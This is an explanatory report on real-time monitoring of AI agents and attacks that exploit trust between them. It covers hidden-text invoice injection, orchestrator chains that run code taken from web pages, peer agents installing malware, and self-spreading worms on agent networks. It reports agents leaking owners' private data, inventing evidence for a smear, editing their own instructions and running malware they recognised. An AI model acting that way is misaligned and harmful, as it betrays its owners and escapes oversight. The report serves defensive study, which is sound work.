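# Monitoring AI agents in real time, and attacks that exploit trust between AI systems

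## What AI agents are, how they trust one another, and what monitoring means

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it reaches a stopping point. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, search the web and process payments, and increasingly they let agents hand work to other agents. Monitoring agents means recording their actions, judging whether any are harmful, and stopping those that are. Much of this is ordinary computer security, but it became urgent in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

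### Two agents and an invoice

Suppose a company receives its bills by email. An invoice agent watches the mailbox, opens each attachment and picks out the supplier, the amount and the bank account. It cannot pay anything itself, so when an invoice looks right, the agent sends a request to a payment agent, which has access to the company's bank account and makes the transfer.

The model inside the invoice agent starts with text containing the company's instructions, a list of the tools it may use, and the new email. It writes a request to use one of the tools, for example to open the attachment. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the harness, reads the request, opens the file, adds its contents to the text and runs the model again. The next request might be to look up an order number. Each such action is a tool call, and other examples are running a command, sending a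 message and changing a file. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent's trajectory is the full record of one task, with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results in order.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer's code sets the sequence of steps in advance. A monitor can check a workflow against that sequence, but an agent may take a different valid route each time it does the same job.

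Two or more agents that pass each other messages or tasks form a multi-agent system. Often one of them, the orchestrator, assigns the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts, creates three to five subagents to search at the same time, and combines their results. Anthropic reports that running the subagents in parallel and letting each use several tools at once cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. The invoice and payment agents have no orchestrator. They are peers that may send each other requests or data. The finance department has given the invoice agent permission to request payments on its behalf. This permission is called delegated authority, and an agent may be able to pass it on to another agent.

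Now suppose an outsider emails a fake invoice with a line hidden in white text on the white page. The line states that the supplier's bank details have changed, that payment should go to a new account, and that the finance director has approved this. The invoice agent's model reads the line with the rest of the invoice and copies the new account number into its request, and the payment agent sends the money to that account.

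This is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely because a database can keep commands and data apart. Prompt injection is harder to prevent because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between the company's instructions and the contents of an invoice. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to prioritize the real instructions or by marking outside content as data. Filters for known phrases do poorly because attackers can always reword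 the phrases. David C thinks it very possible that no complete cure will ever exist.

### Three questions inside the word "trust"

The payment agent trusts the invoice agent when it acts on the invoice agent's messages without checking further. It could check three separate things: whether the sender is who it claims to be, whether the sender is entitled to make the request, and whether the content of the request is sound.

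Identity is the most familiar of these. Agents prove who they are with secret keys or tokens, so an attacker who steals the invoice agent's key can send requests in its name. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and that systems refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted registry.

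A correctly identified agent can still ask for something outside its job. If a calendar agent requests a bank transfer, the payment agent should refuse. The six agencies warn about systems that check permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can keep using an "allow" decision that is no longer valid.

The fake invoice attack passes both of these checks because the invoice agent did send the request and is authorised to request payments. The account, however, belongs to the attacker. The invoice agent's key confirms who sent the request but not where the account number came from. To catch the fraud, the payment agent would need to compare the number with a source the attacker could not write to, such as the company's own supplier records.

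Standards bodies have begun to distinguish these issues. In a concept paper on identity and access management for agents, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists identification, authorization, auditing and preventing prompt injection as separate subjects for comment. Better identification alone would not stop the fake invoice.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) ranks the sources of an agent's instructions: the developer first, then the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and last the environment, meaning documents, web pages and whatever else tools return. Chu argues that most agents treat material from the environment as if it came from a higher-ranked source, and traces every tool-based attack in the survey to this inversion. This strong claim rests on one person's classification of the literature. The survey also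 describes agents accepting messages from peers because of the peer's role or rank. The invoice attack combines the two problems. The attacker's line starts at the bottom of the ranking, as text in a stranger's email. Once the invoice agent has repeated it, it reaches the payment agent as a request from a peer with the right role, and nobody has checked it on the way. Getting an agent to do something harmful through a request or data that it accepts because a trusted agent sent it is called inter-agent trust exploitation.

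### The confused deputy

Operating systems had this problem decades before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which customers used to prepare their programs for running, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so staff gave it a licence to write to any file there. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The billing file was in the same system directory, and one user learned its name and gave it as the output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

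The compiler had permission to write there, and nobody had impersonated it. Hardy explains that it held some authority from the customer who ran it and some from the system, and had no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which a less privileged party steers into using its authority on that party's behalf.

The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could refuse that file name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and staff would add more. It could refuse the whole directory, but some users were allowed to put output there. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, and then found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler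 a capability for the output file, and those with no right to use the billing file would have no capability to give for that file.

A similar approach would help with the invoices. The company could build the payment agent to accept only references to supplier records that finance staff have created, not account numbers. The attacker's new account would have no such record, so the agent could not pay it. An inflated bill from a real supplier would still get through.

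David C doubts that the old remedy fully works for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable" deputies. Tymshare's compiler always did what its code specified and was confused only about which permission applied. With a model, the attacker's text can change the task itself. He therefore puts more weight on using fixed rules outside the model to limit what a deceived agent can do. He also passes on the principle that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An invoice agent that has just opened a stranger's email could then not request payments. This is safe, but it defeats the agent's purpose unless a person or a fixed rule approves each payment instead.

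### Checking before the action or after it

The model only requests actions and the harness performs them, so a check can run in between. Review before execution holds a tool call until a rule, a model or a person allows it. Review after execution checks the records of completed actions and raises alerts.

Microsoft (2026) illustrates the first approach with a finance agent that reads an invoice mailbox. An email contains hidden instructions to search the company's files for sensitive information and send it to the attacker. Before the agent runs any tool, the system sends Defender, Microsoft's security product, the planned action, the results of earlier steps, and the context of the email that started the task. Defender blocks the search, the system logs the attempt, and an alert goes to the security team. This is a vendor's scenario for its own product, and Microsoft gives no figures for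 how often the check misses an attack or blocks legitimate work.

The second of those errors is easy to underrate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a monitor wrongly flags. If a company's agents make 10,000 harmless tool calls a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, staff face 100 false alarms a day. With review before execution, each false alarm also delays somebody's work. Review after execution avoids that delay and can cover a whole trajectory, which may show a pattern that no single call reveals, but it comes too late to stop a harmful action such as a fraudulent payment. The choice between them should depend on whether anyone can undo the action. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want human approval wherever an error would be damaging or hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide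 which actions those are.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor can draw on three kinds of record, and the fake invoice would leave a different trace in each.

| Record | Where it comes from | What the fake invoice would leave there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure logs | Operating systems, networks and servers | A normal login by the payment agent and a connection to the bank |
| Tool calls | The harness | The invoice agent's request, then the transfer with its amount and account number |
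| Reasoning text, or chain of thought | The model, which writes it before acting or answering | Perhaps a remark that the invoice gives new bank details |

Ordinary security work relies mainly on infrastructure logs, which show almost nothing here. The six agencies describe a comparable hypothetical case in which a procurement agent has broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through it. Every action runs under a trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late.

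Tool calls are more informative if the monitor reads their contents. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic monitors its research agents' patterns of decisions and interactions without reading individual conversations. This helped its engineers find faults, but it would probably miss the fake invoice, because the agents, the tools and their order are all as usual and only the account number is new.

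Unlike the other two records, reasoning text can show why an agent did something. But it may be incomplete or misleading, and the agencies recommend flagging any mismatch between what an agent says it intends to do and what it then does. They also advise checking agents' reports against system logs and denying agents write access to those logs. Agents' logs are hard to read because they are long, repetitive and loosely structured, and some tools operate where the monitoring system can't record them.

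### Response time and lateral movement

Finding a harmful action is only part of stopping it. Response time is the time from the harmful action to its containment, such as when someone revokes the agent's access. It includes logging, detection, assessment and the decision to act. For example, a record might take one minute to reach the monitor, which needs another minute to flag it. The alert then waits twenty minutes for an analyst, who takes eight more to decide. That half hour would be respectable for a human team, but an agent that makes one tool call every five seconds will have made 360 calls by then. Machine speed is a pace of action set by computation, faster than people can review each step.

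In half an hour an attacker may also have moved from the system that the alert came from to others it can reach, which is called lateral movement. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's hypothetical cases, an attacker compromises a scheduling component inside a customer-support system and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In a conventional network this usually takes a stolen password or a software flaw in another machine. Between agents that accept each other's requests, a message that looks like any other may be enough. Can a monitor, or the people who read its alerts, recognise that a trusted agent is passing on an attacker's instruction and stop the action before it does harm?

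## Experiments in which one agent asks another to run malicious code

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but experiments published in 2025 suggest that a model that won't install malware for a stranger will often do it for another agent. Monitoring would matter less if models refused these requests too. Why they comply is less clear, and the reason affects which defences would work.

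### The same malware by three routes

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents controlled by 18 different language models install malware on their host computers. Each agent had a terminal tool, which let it run commands on its host. The malicious prompt contained an encoded program, commands to unpack and start it, and a message pressing the model to run them. An attempt succeeded if the program started and connected back to the researchers' machine, which would give a real attacker remote control. The team ran the experiments on isolated virtual machines.

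In the direct injection test, the researchers sent the prompt to the agent as its user. In the poisoned document test, they hid the prompt in a document as tiny white text, then asked the agent an innocent question that led it to look the document up. Many agents search a document collection before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In the peer request test, one agent read the poisoned document and asked another agent, which had a terminal, to run the commands, so the first agent did not need a terminal of its own.

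The models dated from July 2025 or earlier and came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers combined two messages with three sets of commands to make six prompts, and tried each prompt up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. Their detailed results give the outcome for each of the 108 model-prompt pairs.

| Route | Vulnerable models | Pairings in which the malware ran |
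| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct injection | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Poisoned document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Peer request | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

When the attack came through a document or a peer agent, the user usually still received a correct answer to the original question. The user could not have told from that answer that an attacker now controlled the computer.

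### Why other papers cite lower figures

Earlier versions of the paper reported success rates of 41.2% for direct injection (7 of 17 models), 52.9% for poisoned documents (9 of 17) and 82.4% for peer requests (14 of 17), and other papers still cite those numbers. In the latest version, which covers 18 models, the direct injection count rose from 7 to 17. The extra model can account for only one of those 10 added successes, so most of the rise must come from changes in how the researchers tested the models or counted successes.

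The "any attempt" rule probably explains much of the difference. Under direct injection, the least effective of the six prompts worked on 9 of the 18 models and the most effective worked on 16, so testing a single weak prompt would give a result close to the old one. The latest percentages are best read as the share of models that an attacker can compromise by trying several wordings, and they overstate the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

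The revision also weakens the evidence that models trust other agents more than they trust people. In the old figures, peer requests succeeded against more models than direct injection did, by 41 percentage points. In the new figures, the gap is under 6 points, a difference of one model.

### Special trust or general readiness

Lupinacci and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safety rules to their requests. The best evidence for this comes from Meta's Llama 4, which ran the malware on none of the six prompts under direct injection or through a document, but on four when a peer agent asked. Claude 4 Sonnet ran it on one prompt under direct injection and on four when a peer asked. For Claude 4 Opus, the counts were two and five.

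Most of the other models did not behave like this. Compared with direct injection, peer requests led six of the 18 models to run the malware on more prompts, seven on the same number and five on fewer. The results also depended on which of two messages was used. With the message that urged the model to act immediately, the attack worked in 49 of 54 pairings through a peer and in 33 directly. With the message that ordered the model to run the commands before answering any question, it worked in 39 pairings through a peer and in 47 directly. If models trusted their peers more, the peer route should have done better with both messages. However, this comparison doesn't isolate trust, because the peer route also fails when the first agent never passes the commands on.

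A simpler explanation is that an agent given a terminal to run commands runs the ones it receives. Five of the models recognised the direct prompt as malicious and ran the program anyway. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute this to models treating the presence of a tool as permission to use it. That would also explain why models comply with requests from peer agents, without assuming any special trust between them.

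Agents also do a lot for people they have no reason to trust. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested whether agents would take requests from people other than their owners, including outsiders the owner had never mentioned. The agents carried out most of these requests, in one case disclosing 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to transfer their configuration files. The people asking were neither peers nor owners, so trust between agents cannot explain the result.

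An experimenter could separate the two explanations by sending the same agent an identical request and changing only the stated sender, which could be its user, a peer agent or a stranger. The experimenter would then repeat the test with a request outside the agent's job, such as asking a translation agent to run a program. If models especially trust peers, naming a peer as the sender should raise compliance with both requests. If they will do anything that fits their job, compliance should be much lower for the request outside the job and should change little with the sender.

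Lupinacci and colleagues did not make this comparison. They kept the agents' internal structure the same and argue that this isolates the effect of trust between agents. But the wording changed along with the sender, because the peer passed on the commands without the pushy message that accompanied them under direct injection. The system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, also changed. In the peer test, it told the agent that other agents invoke it "to complete specific operations". Either change could make the commands look more like routine work, which could explain Llama 4's reversal.

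### Separating the wording from the sender

In a later experiment that comes closer, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner agent that turns a task into steps and an executor agent that carries them out (*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*). They point out that earlier work tended to change several things at once. For instance, in one study of agents that debate each other, rewriting the prompts raised harmful output from 28% to 80%, but nobody tested the rewritten prompts on a single agent.

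Liu and colleagues wrote 30 harmful requests, each in a blunt and a disguised form. One blunt request was to transfer $5,000 to an attacker, and its disguised form was to process a vendor payment for an invoice. They sent both forms straight to the executor to measure the effect of the disguise. They also passed the disguised requests through the planner and delivered its output to the executor in two ways, either as an ordinary user message or with a system prompt stating that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. Comparing these two deliveries is the closest the study comes to measuring trust in a peer.

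The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each executor complied. To test the disguise, the researchers added 84 attacks adapted from existing safety tests, for a total of 114.

| Executor | Disguising the request | Stating that the planner approved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | +16 | +2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | −17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +16 | +11 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | +24 | +16 |

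The disguise had a clear effect on three of the four models. The planner's statement of approval had no consistent effect, and it made Claude more cautious, but none of the approval results is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. If models generally deferred to peers, the planner's approval should have shifted all four in the same direction.

The wording of the approval mattered a great deal, though. In a smaller follow-up with disguised requests, the researchers replaced the statement with an instruction to evaluate the task independently. Compliance fell from 60% to 13% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek. Developers could easily make this change, but Liu and colleagues did not report whether the sceptical wording also made the executors refuse legitimate work.

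The executors had no tools and only wrote text, so the study measures willingness to comply, not harm done. Another model judged whether each answer complied, and different judges put GPT-4o-mini's compliance anywhere from 20% to 48% on the same outputs. The approval condition is closer to the missing comparison than the malware experiment was, but it still does not isolate the effect of the sender, because it combines the sender's role with a claim that somebody has already checked the task.

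Some models may be unable to tell that a message comes from another agent. Chat models receive each message with a role label, such as system or user, and *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) notes that agents in multi-agent systems often instruct each other through the user role. A peer's request then reaches the model in the same form as a request from the person it serves, so apparent trust in peers could be ordinary obedience to the user.

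Some evidence suggests that the sender's status matters when a model knows about it. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), researchers had one agent make unsafe requests to another and varied which of them had the higher status. Agents complied more often when they had the lower status. The requests came from a general set of prompts that models should refuse, one of which asks for a dirty joke, so the result is only weak evidence about whether agents would run malware. The study also did not compare requests from an agent with requests from a person.

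On the present evidence, models' readiness to carry out plausible work explains more of the results than special trust in peers does, although a few models, Llama 4 above all, may have both. If readiness is the main cause, limiting what the tools can do and checking whether each action serves the original task makes more sense than training models to be more suspicious of messages from agents, which would address special trust. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that constraining the tools may reduce the problem. Whichever is the main cause, identity checks would not have stopped the attack, as with the fake invoice.

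### From a web page to the agent that runs code

In the malware experiment, one agent directly asked another to run the code, but larger systems often put an orchestrator between the agent that reads outside material and the agent that can run code. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied several published frameworks of this kind and found that an attacker could get them to run malicious code using only a web page or a file.

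Suppose a user asks the system to summarise a web page, and the orchestrator gives the job to an agent that browses the web. The page contains a fake error message saying that the reader must run some code to see the contents. The browsing agent cannot run code, so it reports the error to the orchestrator. The orchestrator treats this report as a progress update and, to get past the error, tells the agent that runs code to follow the instructions. That agent receives a normal assignment from the orchestrator, which is authorised to assign it work, and runs the attacker's program.

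When the agents ran on GPT-4o, attacks from web pages succeeded in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. With some other combinations of model and orchestrator, the attacks succeeded every time. The model's safety training was the same in all the GPT-4o systems, so the difference of up to 32 percentage points came from how the developers had arranged the agents.

The attacks also worked when the individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused to perform harmful actions, because the agents in the chain never face the request that they would refuse. The browsing agent only has to describe a page, and the orchestrator only has to plan around an obstacle. The agent that runs the code gets its instruction from the orchestrator and doesn't see the stranger's web page. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem spread over several programs. A developer who tests each agent by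 asking it to run a stranger's program would see three refusals and could wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

Liu and colleagues also found that their planner made the system safer when it refused, but gave little protection once it had agreed to plan. When a Claude planner refused a blunt harmful request, the GPT-4o-mini executor complied 6% of the time. When the planner turned the request into steps, the executor complied 79% of the time, compared with 64% for disguised requests that it received directly. Part of the difference between refused and planned requests may come from selection, since a planner is likely to refuse the most blatant requests and let through those that the executor would have accepted anyway.

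Dividing work among agents doesn't always have this effect. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) compared four ways of organising agents, all using GPT-4o, and measured how often they finished their tasks and how often they obeyed the security policy. AutoGen, a framework in which a coordinator hands out sub-tasks, finished the most tasks (96.8%) but had the lowest compliance (38.5%). The researchers suggest that each agent considered only its own sub-task, such as writing a database query, and none considered the whole policy. A single agent that had to reason before each action complied 72.1% of the time. ChatDev, in which several agents debate decisions, complied 70.3% of the time. The debates took more turns, but they gave the agents a chance to notice a violation before acting on it.

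### Turning trust up and down

The experiments so far looked for signs of trust in agents' behavior. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead set the level of trust themselves and measured how much confidential information an agent gave away. In their experiments, which involved no malware or attacker, one agent, the custodian, held sensitive information, and another, the seeker, asked for help with a legitimate task.

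In one scenario, the seeker is a project manager who needs next quarter's staff costs. The total payroll is enough, so a custodian that also gives each person's name and salary discloses more than the task requires. The researchers expected a custodian with low trust to give only the total, one with default trust to add averages for each role, and one with high trust to hand over individual records. In another scenario, the seeker wants an access code to repair part of a submarine.

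They wrote 19 scenarios, set in a company, a deep-sea archaeology project and a Mars colony. They gave the custodian a trust score of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 conversations across three agent frameworks and four models: DeepSeek, Qwen, a GPT model and the small Llama-3-8B. Their main measure is the over-exposure rate, calculated separately for each scenario and trust score:

over-exposure rate = conversations that disclose more than the task needs ÷ all conversations

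If 30 out of 100 conversations at high trust reveal individual salaries, the over-exposure rate is 0.3. Under the strictest version, any sensitive or unauthorised item counts as too much, so the researchers treat that result as an upper bound. Authorization drift measures how strongly the over-exposure rate responds to the trust score. A custodian that leaks often, and equally so at all three trust scores, has a high over-exposure rate but no drift.

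Higher trust helped the agents finish their tasks and also led to more over-exposure. The pattern appeared across the models and frameworks, though its strength varied. Xu and colleagues call it the trust-vulnerability paradox.

The result is less surprising than its name suggests, because raising the trust score did more than tell the custodian that the seeker was reliable. It also changed how readily the custodian refused or asked for verification, how thoroughly it had to remove personal details, and how much extra detail it added. An agent with looser disclosure rules will disclose more, whatever it thinks of the other agent. A better test of trust would change only the description of the seeker, for instance by stating that the two had worked together without problems for a year, and keep the disclosure rules the same.

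The experiment is more useful as a model of what companies do when they set up agents. A company that trusts an agent usually also gives it wider access and fewer checks, and the study shows that this has a downside even when nobody attacks. The researchers also tested two remedies that reduced both over-exposure and drift. One splits a secret into pieces held separately, so that the seeker must collect several to reconstruct it. The other adds a guardian agent that supervises the exchange.

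### Newer models

AI companies have replaced most of the models in these experiments, and GPT-4o, used in several of them, dates from 2024. As of October 2026, no one was known to have repeated the malware, web page or trust-score experiments on models released that year. Even Liu and colleagues, whose work appeared in July 2026, used small or older models. It's therefore unknown whether a current model would run the malware that peer agents requested in Lupinacci and colleagues' experiments.

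The encoded program was a crude attack, and better safety training may have made newer models more likely to recognise it. It's less clear that training would help against the web page attack, where no agent sees anything that looks like a complete attack. Newer models may also be better at working around obstacles, and the fake error message exploits that skill.

In *The Pushback Paradox* (October 2026), researchers gave twelve models the same scenario and instruction in two tests and scored how far each one deferred to the user, with 1 meaning full compliance. The scores ranged from 0.025 to 1, and seven models followed the instruction in both tests. The researchers warn that a compliant agent would pass on an exploitative instruction from another agent, while one that resists may also be hard to stop. They connected no tools, and a model may behave differently when its choice has a real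 effect. Still, because the models differed so widely, the 100% that Lupinacci and colleagues found in 2025 is a poor guide to any particular model in use today.

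## Malicious messages that spread through a network of agents

In the experiments so far, the attack ended when an agent ran the code or gave up the data. An attacker can go further by telling each agent to pass the message on, so that every agent that obeys delivers the attack to the next one without further work from the attacker. A worm is software that copies itself between computers. Conventional worms usually exploit a software flaw on each machine they enter, but a worm made of text only needs agents that read messages and act on them.

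The idea of malicious messages that spread between agents dates from 2024. *Agent Smith* (2024) simulated up to a million agents that all ran the same model and chatted in random pairs. One doctored image was put into one agent's memory, and the infection spread to almost all the others. Later that year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) did much the same with text. The first agent in a chain received a poisoned email, PDF or web page containing instructions for every agent to copy into its output. An agent with database access added private records to the text, and an agent that could write code sent them to the attacker. Both teams built their networks for the experiment, so the agents had no history with each other and no owners to answer to.

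### A relay game on Microsoft's platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a sandboxed internal platform where more than 100 agents were already running, each acting for a particular person. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. Every few minutes a timer woke each agent, which could then post on a forum, send direct messages, schedule meetings, spend currency or trade goods. By the time of the test, the agents had been talking for weeks and had built reputations from each other's votes. As safeguards, the platform already limited tool use, made agents wait 30 minutes between posts, and blocked those with low reputations from certain tools.

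For the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message that presented the task as a relay game. The agent was to look up private data in its owner's wallet, send it back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group did this. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. It used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners, and used up part of the tool allowances that the agents needed for other work.

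The loop stopped only when the agents reached their action limits, and by then every agent had disclosed its owner's data. The reputation system did nothing to stop the worm. The delay between posts didn't help either, perhaps because the worm spread by direct message.

Microsoft Research reports no trial of the worm with more than six agents, which is a small group. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, mentions malicious messages passing through more than 100 agents. The detailed account supports only the figure of six, and the whole platform has about 100 agents.

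### Accusations, auditors and go-betweens

In another attack, the researchers manipulated a reputable agent into posting a false claim that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote the post and comment. 42 agents left 299 comments, 108 of them from the agent that had posted the claim. Some agents invented supporting evidence. One agent correctly called the thread a witch hunt but got more downvotes than upvotes, even though voting was supposed to hold back untrustworthy agents. The attacker never posted anything, so nothing on the forum could be traced to it.

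The next attack exploited agents that check before they act. The researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names, and each account wrote to the same agents about an invented audit, naming the other two as auditors who could confirm it. After hearing from all three within eight seconds, one agent replied with the names of five agents it corresponded with, along with a summary, times and message counts for each conversation. Another agent added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, which would keep the instructions in force after the conversation ended. These agents did check, but the attacker controlled everyone they asked. The payment agent in the fake invoice example would have the same problem if it confirmed a new account number by writing to an address on the invoice.

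In the fourth attack, the researchers used one agent as a go-between, telling it that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup and report back. The go-between wrote its own friendly questionnaire rather than forwarding the request, and over five messages the target disclosed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact. The target saw only questions from a helpful colleague, and the go-between's owner didn't know that the agent was working for somebody else.

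Microsoft Research reports no success rates for the last two attacks, saying only that "many" agents complied with the fake auditors. The tests show that these attacks can work on a live network, but not how often.

### Agents that resisted

Some agents refused the auditors' requests. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential." Another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the top posts on the forum, and other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Nobody had told them to do this. The evidence that the manifesto caused the refusals is thin, since only a few agents behaved this way and there are no counts of refusals from before and after it was posted.

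Like the smear, the manifesto spread as a popular post that changed how other agents behaved. An attacker can also write rules for a community. In *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week experiment with six agents on chat servers, a researcher persuaded one agent to help write a constitution for its server on a web page that he could edit. The agent saved the link in its memory. He later added "holidays" with special rules, and on one of these the agent tried to talk other agents into shutting down. He also added a list of banned members, and the agent removed them from the server when he asked it to enforce the bans. The agent also shared the link with other agents without being told to.

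The same agent spread a false alarm just as easily. A researcher posing as its owner reported an emergency involving a dangerous man who did not exist, and the agent emailed the accusation to its whole contact list. Within minutes, people in the study were asking about it.

Agents did better when they could see the whole attack. A researcher asked an agent to broadcast a fake system update containing an encoded block of text that would have told other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false warning. The agent decoded the text, recognised an attempt to steal data, and refused. It refused again when the researcher put the instructions in an image. The constitution, by contrast, had looked harmless when the agent accepted it because the researcher had not yet written the harmful parts. These are single cases, and the researchers warn that attacks that failed for one person sometimes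 worked later for another.

### A worm that survives a restart

Microsoft's relay message needed another agent to keep forwarding it. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm that stays in each agent it infects. (Microsoft Research apparently cites this attack as ClawWorm.) It targets OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, with more than 40,000 active copies. OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing instructions in text files, which the agent can edit, and loads them at the start of every session. The worm persuades the agent to add two entries to one of these files. The first makes the agent carry out the attacker's task at the start of each session, and the second makes it pass the worm on whenever it is active in a shared channel.

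The researchers tested unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network. The worm arrived through a link to a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a direct message. Across 2,250 trials with five models, it established itself, ran and spread 63% of the time. The rate was 40% for Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, and 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Add-ons had the highest success rate, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. In a separate set of 90 infections, no agent had removed the worm after five restarts.

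Zhang and colleagues also tested defences on four of the models. Warnings in the agent's own instructions cut the worm's overall success rate from 65% to 37% at best. The warning and the worm were in the same file, and agents often followed the worm because its steps were more specific. The controls built into OpenClaw work outside the model, and they had very different effects.

| Control | Worm entered the file | Attacker's task ran | Agent passed the worm on |
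| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent with limits on its commands still infects others but does no visible harm, so a monitor that watches for dangerous commands would rate it as healthy. The sandbox runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any changes to the instruction files when the session ends, so the worm can't remain in those files. It would also discard changes that the owner wanted, which may be one reason people leave it off. None of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read had the sandbox switched on, although published files may not be typical of private installations.

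### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists use a short equation for an infection in a population that mixes freely:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Here, I is the number of infected agents, t is time, and N is the number of agents in the network. dI/dt is the rate at which I grows. The constant b is the number of agents that one infected agent infects per minute when nearly all the others are still healthy. If an infected agent contacts another every two and a half minutes and infects it half the time, b = 0.2. The term in brackets is the share of agents not yet infected. As the worm spreads, this share shrinks, so more of the messages go to agents that are already infected.

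If one agent is infected at the start, the solution is

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−bt))

Half the network is infected when (N − 1)e^(−bt) equals 1, which gives t = ln(N − 1)/b. For 1,000 agents and b = 0.2 per minute, that is ln(999)/0.2, or about 35 minutes.

| Minutes since the first infection | Infected agents out of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 7 |
| 20 | 52 |
| 30 | 288 |
| 45 | 890 |
| 60 | 994 |

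There is little to notice for the first twenty minutes, but the worm infects most of the network over the next twenty-five. The half-hour human response described earlier would finish just as the worm was spreading fastest. A larger network gives little extra time. With a million agents, half are infected after 69 minutes, only twice as long as with a thousand. Slowing the agents down helps more, since halving b doubles the time.

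The equation so far has no cure in it. If staff or software clean infected agents at a rate g, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again, it becomes

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

The average infection now lasts 1/g minutes. If g is larger than b, the outbreak dies out. In this example, that requires cleaning each agent within five minutes on average. If g is smaller than b, the number of infected agents settles at N(1 − g/b). For a team that takes thirty minutes per agent, that is about 833 of the 1,000 agents.

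Zhang and colleagues applied a version of this model to 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each in contact with five others per interaction cycle. They projected that even if operators cleaned half the infected agents in every cycle, 37% to 58% would stay infected, depending on which language model the agents ran. In their experiments, the researchers followed the worm for no more than five hops.

### Where real networks depart from the model

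The model assumes that identical agents meet at random and that each one keeps infecting others. *Agent Smith* came close to those conditions by design, but in Microsoft's relay each agent forwarded the message to just one other. A single copy adds at most one new victim per hop, so it would need at least 999 hops to reach every agent in a network of 1,000, and it would stop at the first agent that refused. Explosive growth requires agents that send the message to several others or keep sending it, as the OpenClaw worm makes them do.

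Agents can also forget malicious messages. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town in which agents chatted in random pairs and recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the language model rated them. When the malicious text also inflated its own importance score, it infected a population of 10 in 4.7 turns on average and a population of 20 in 6.3. Doubling the population added less than two turns, which fits the model of spread. Without the inflated score, the infection died out quickly.

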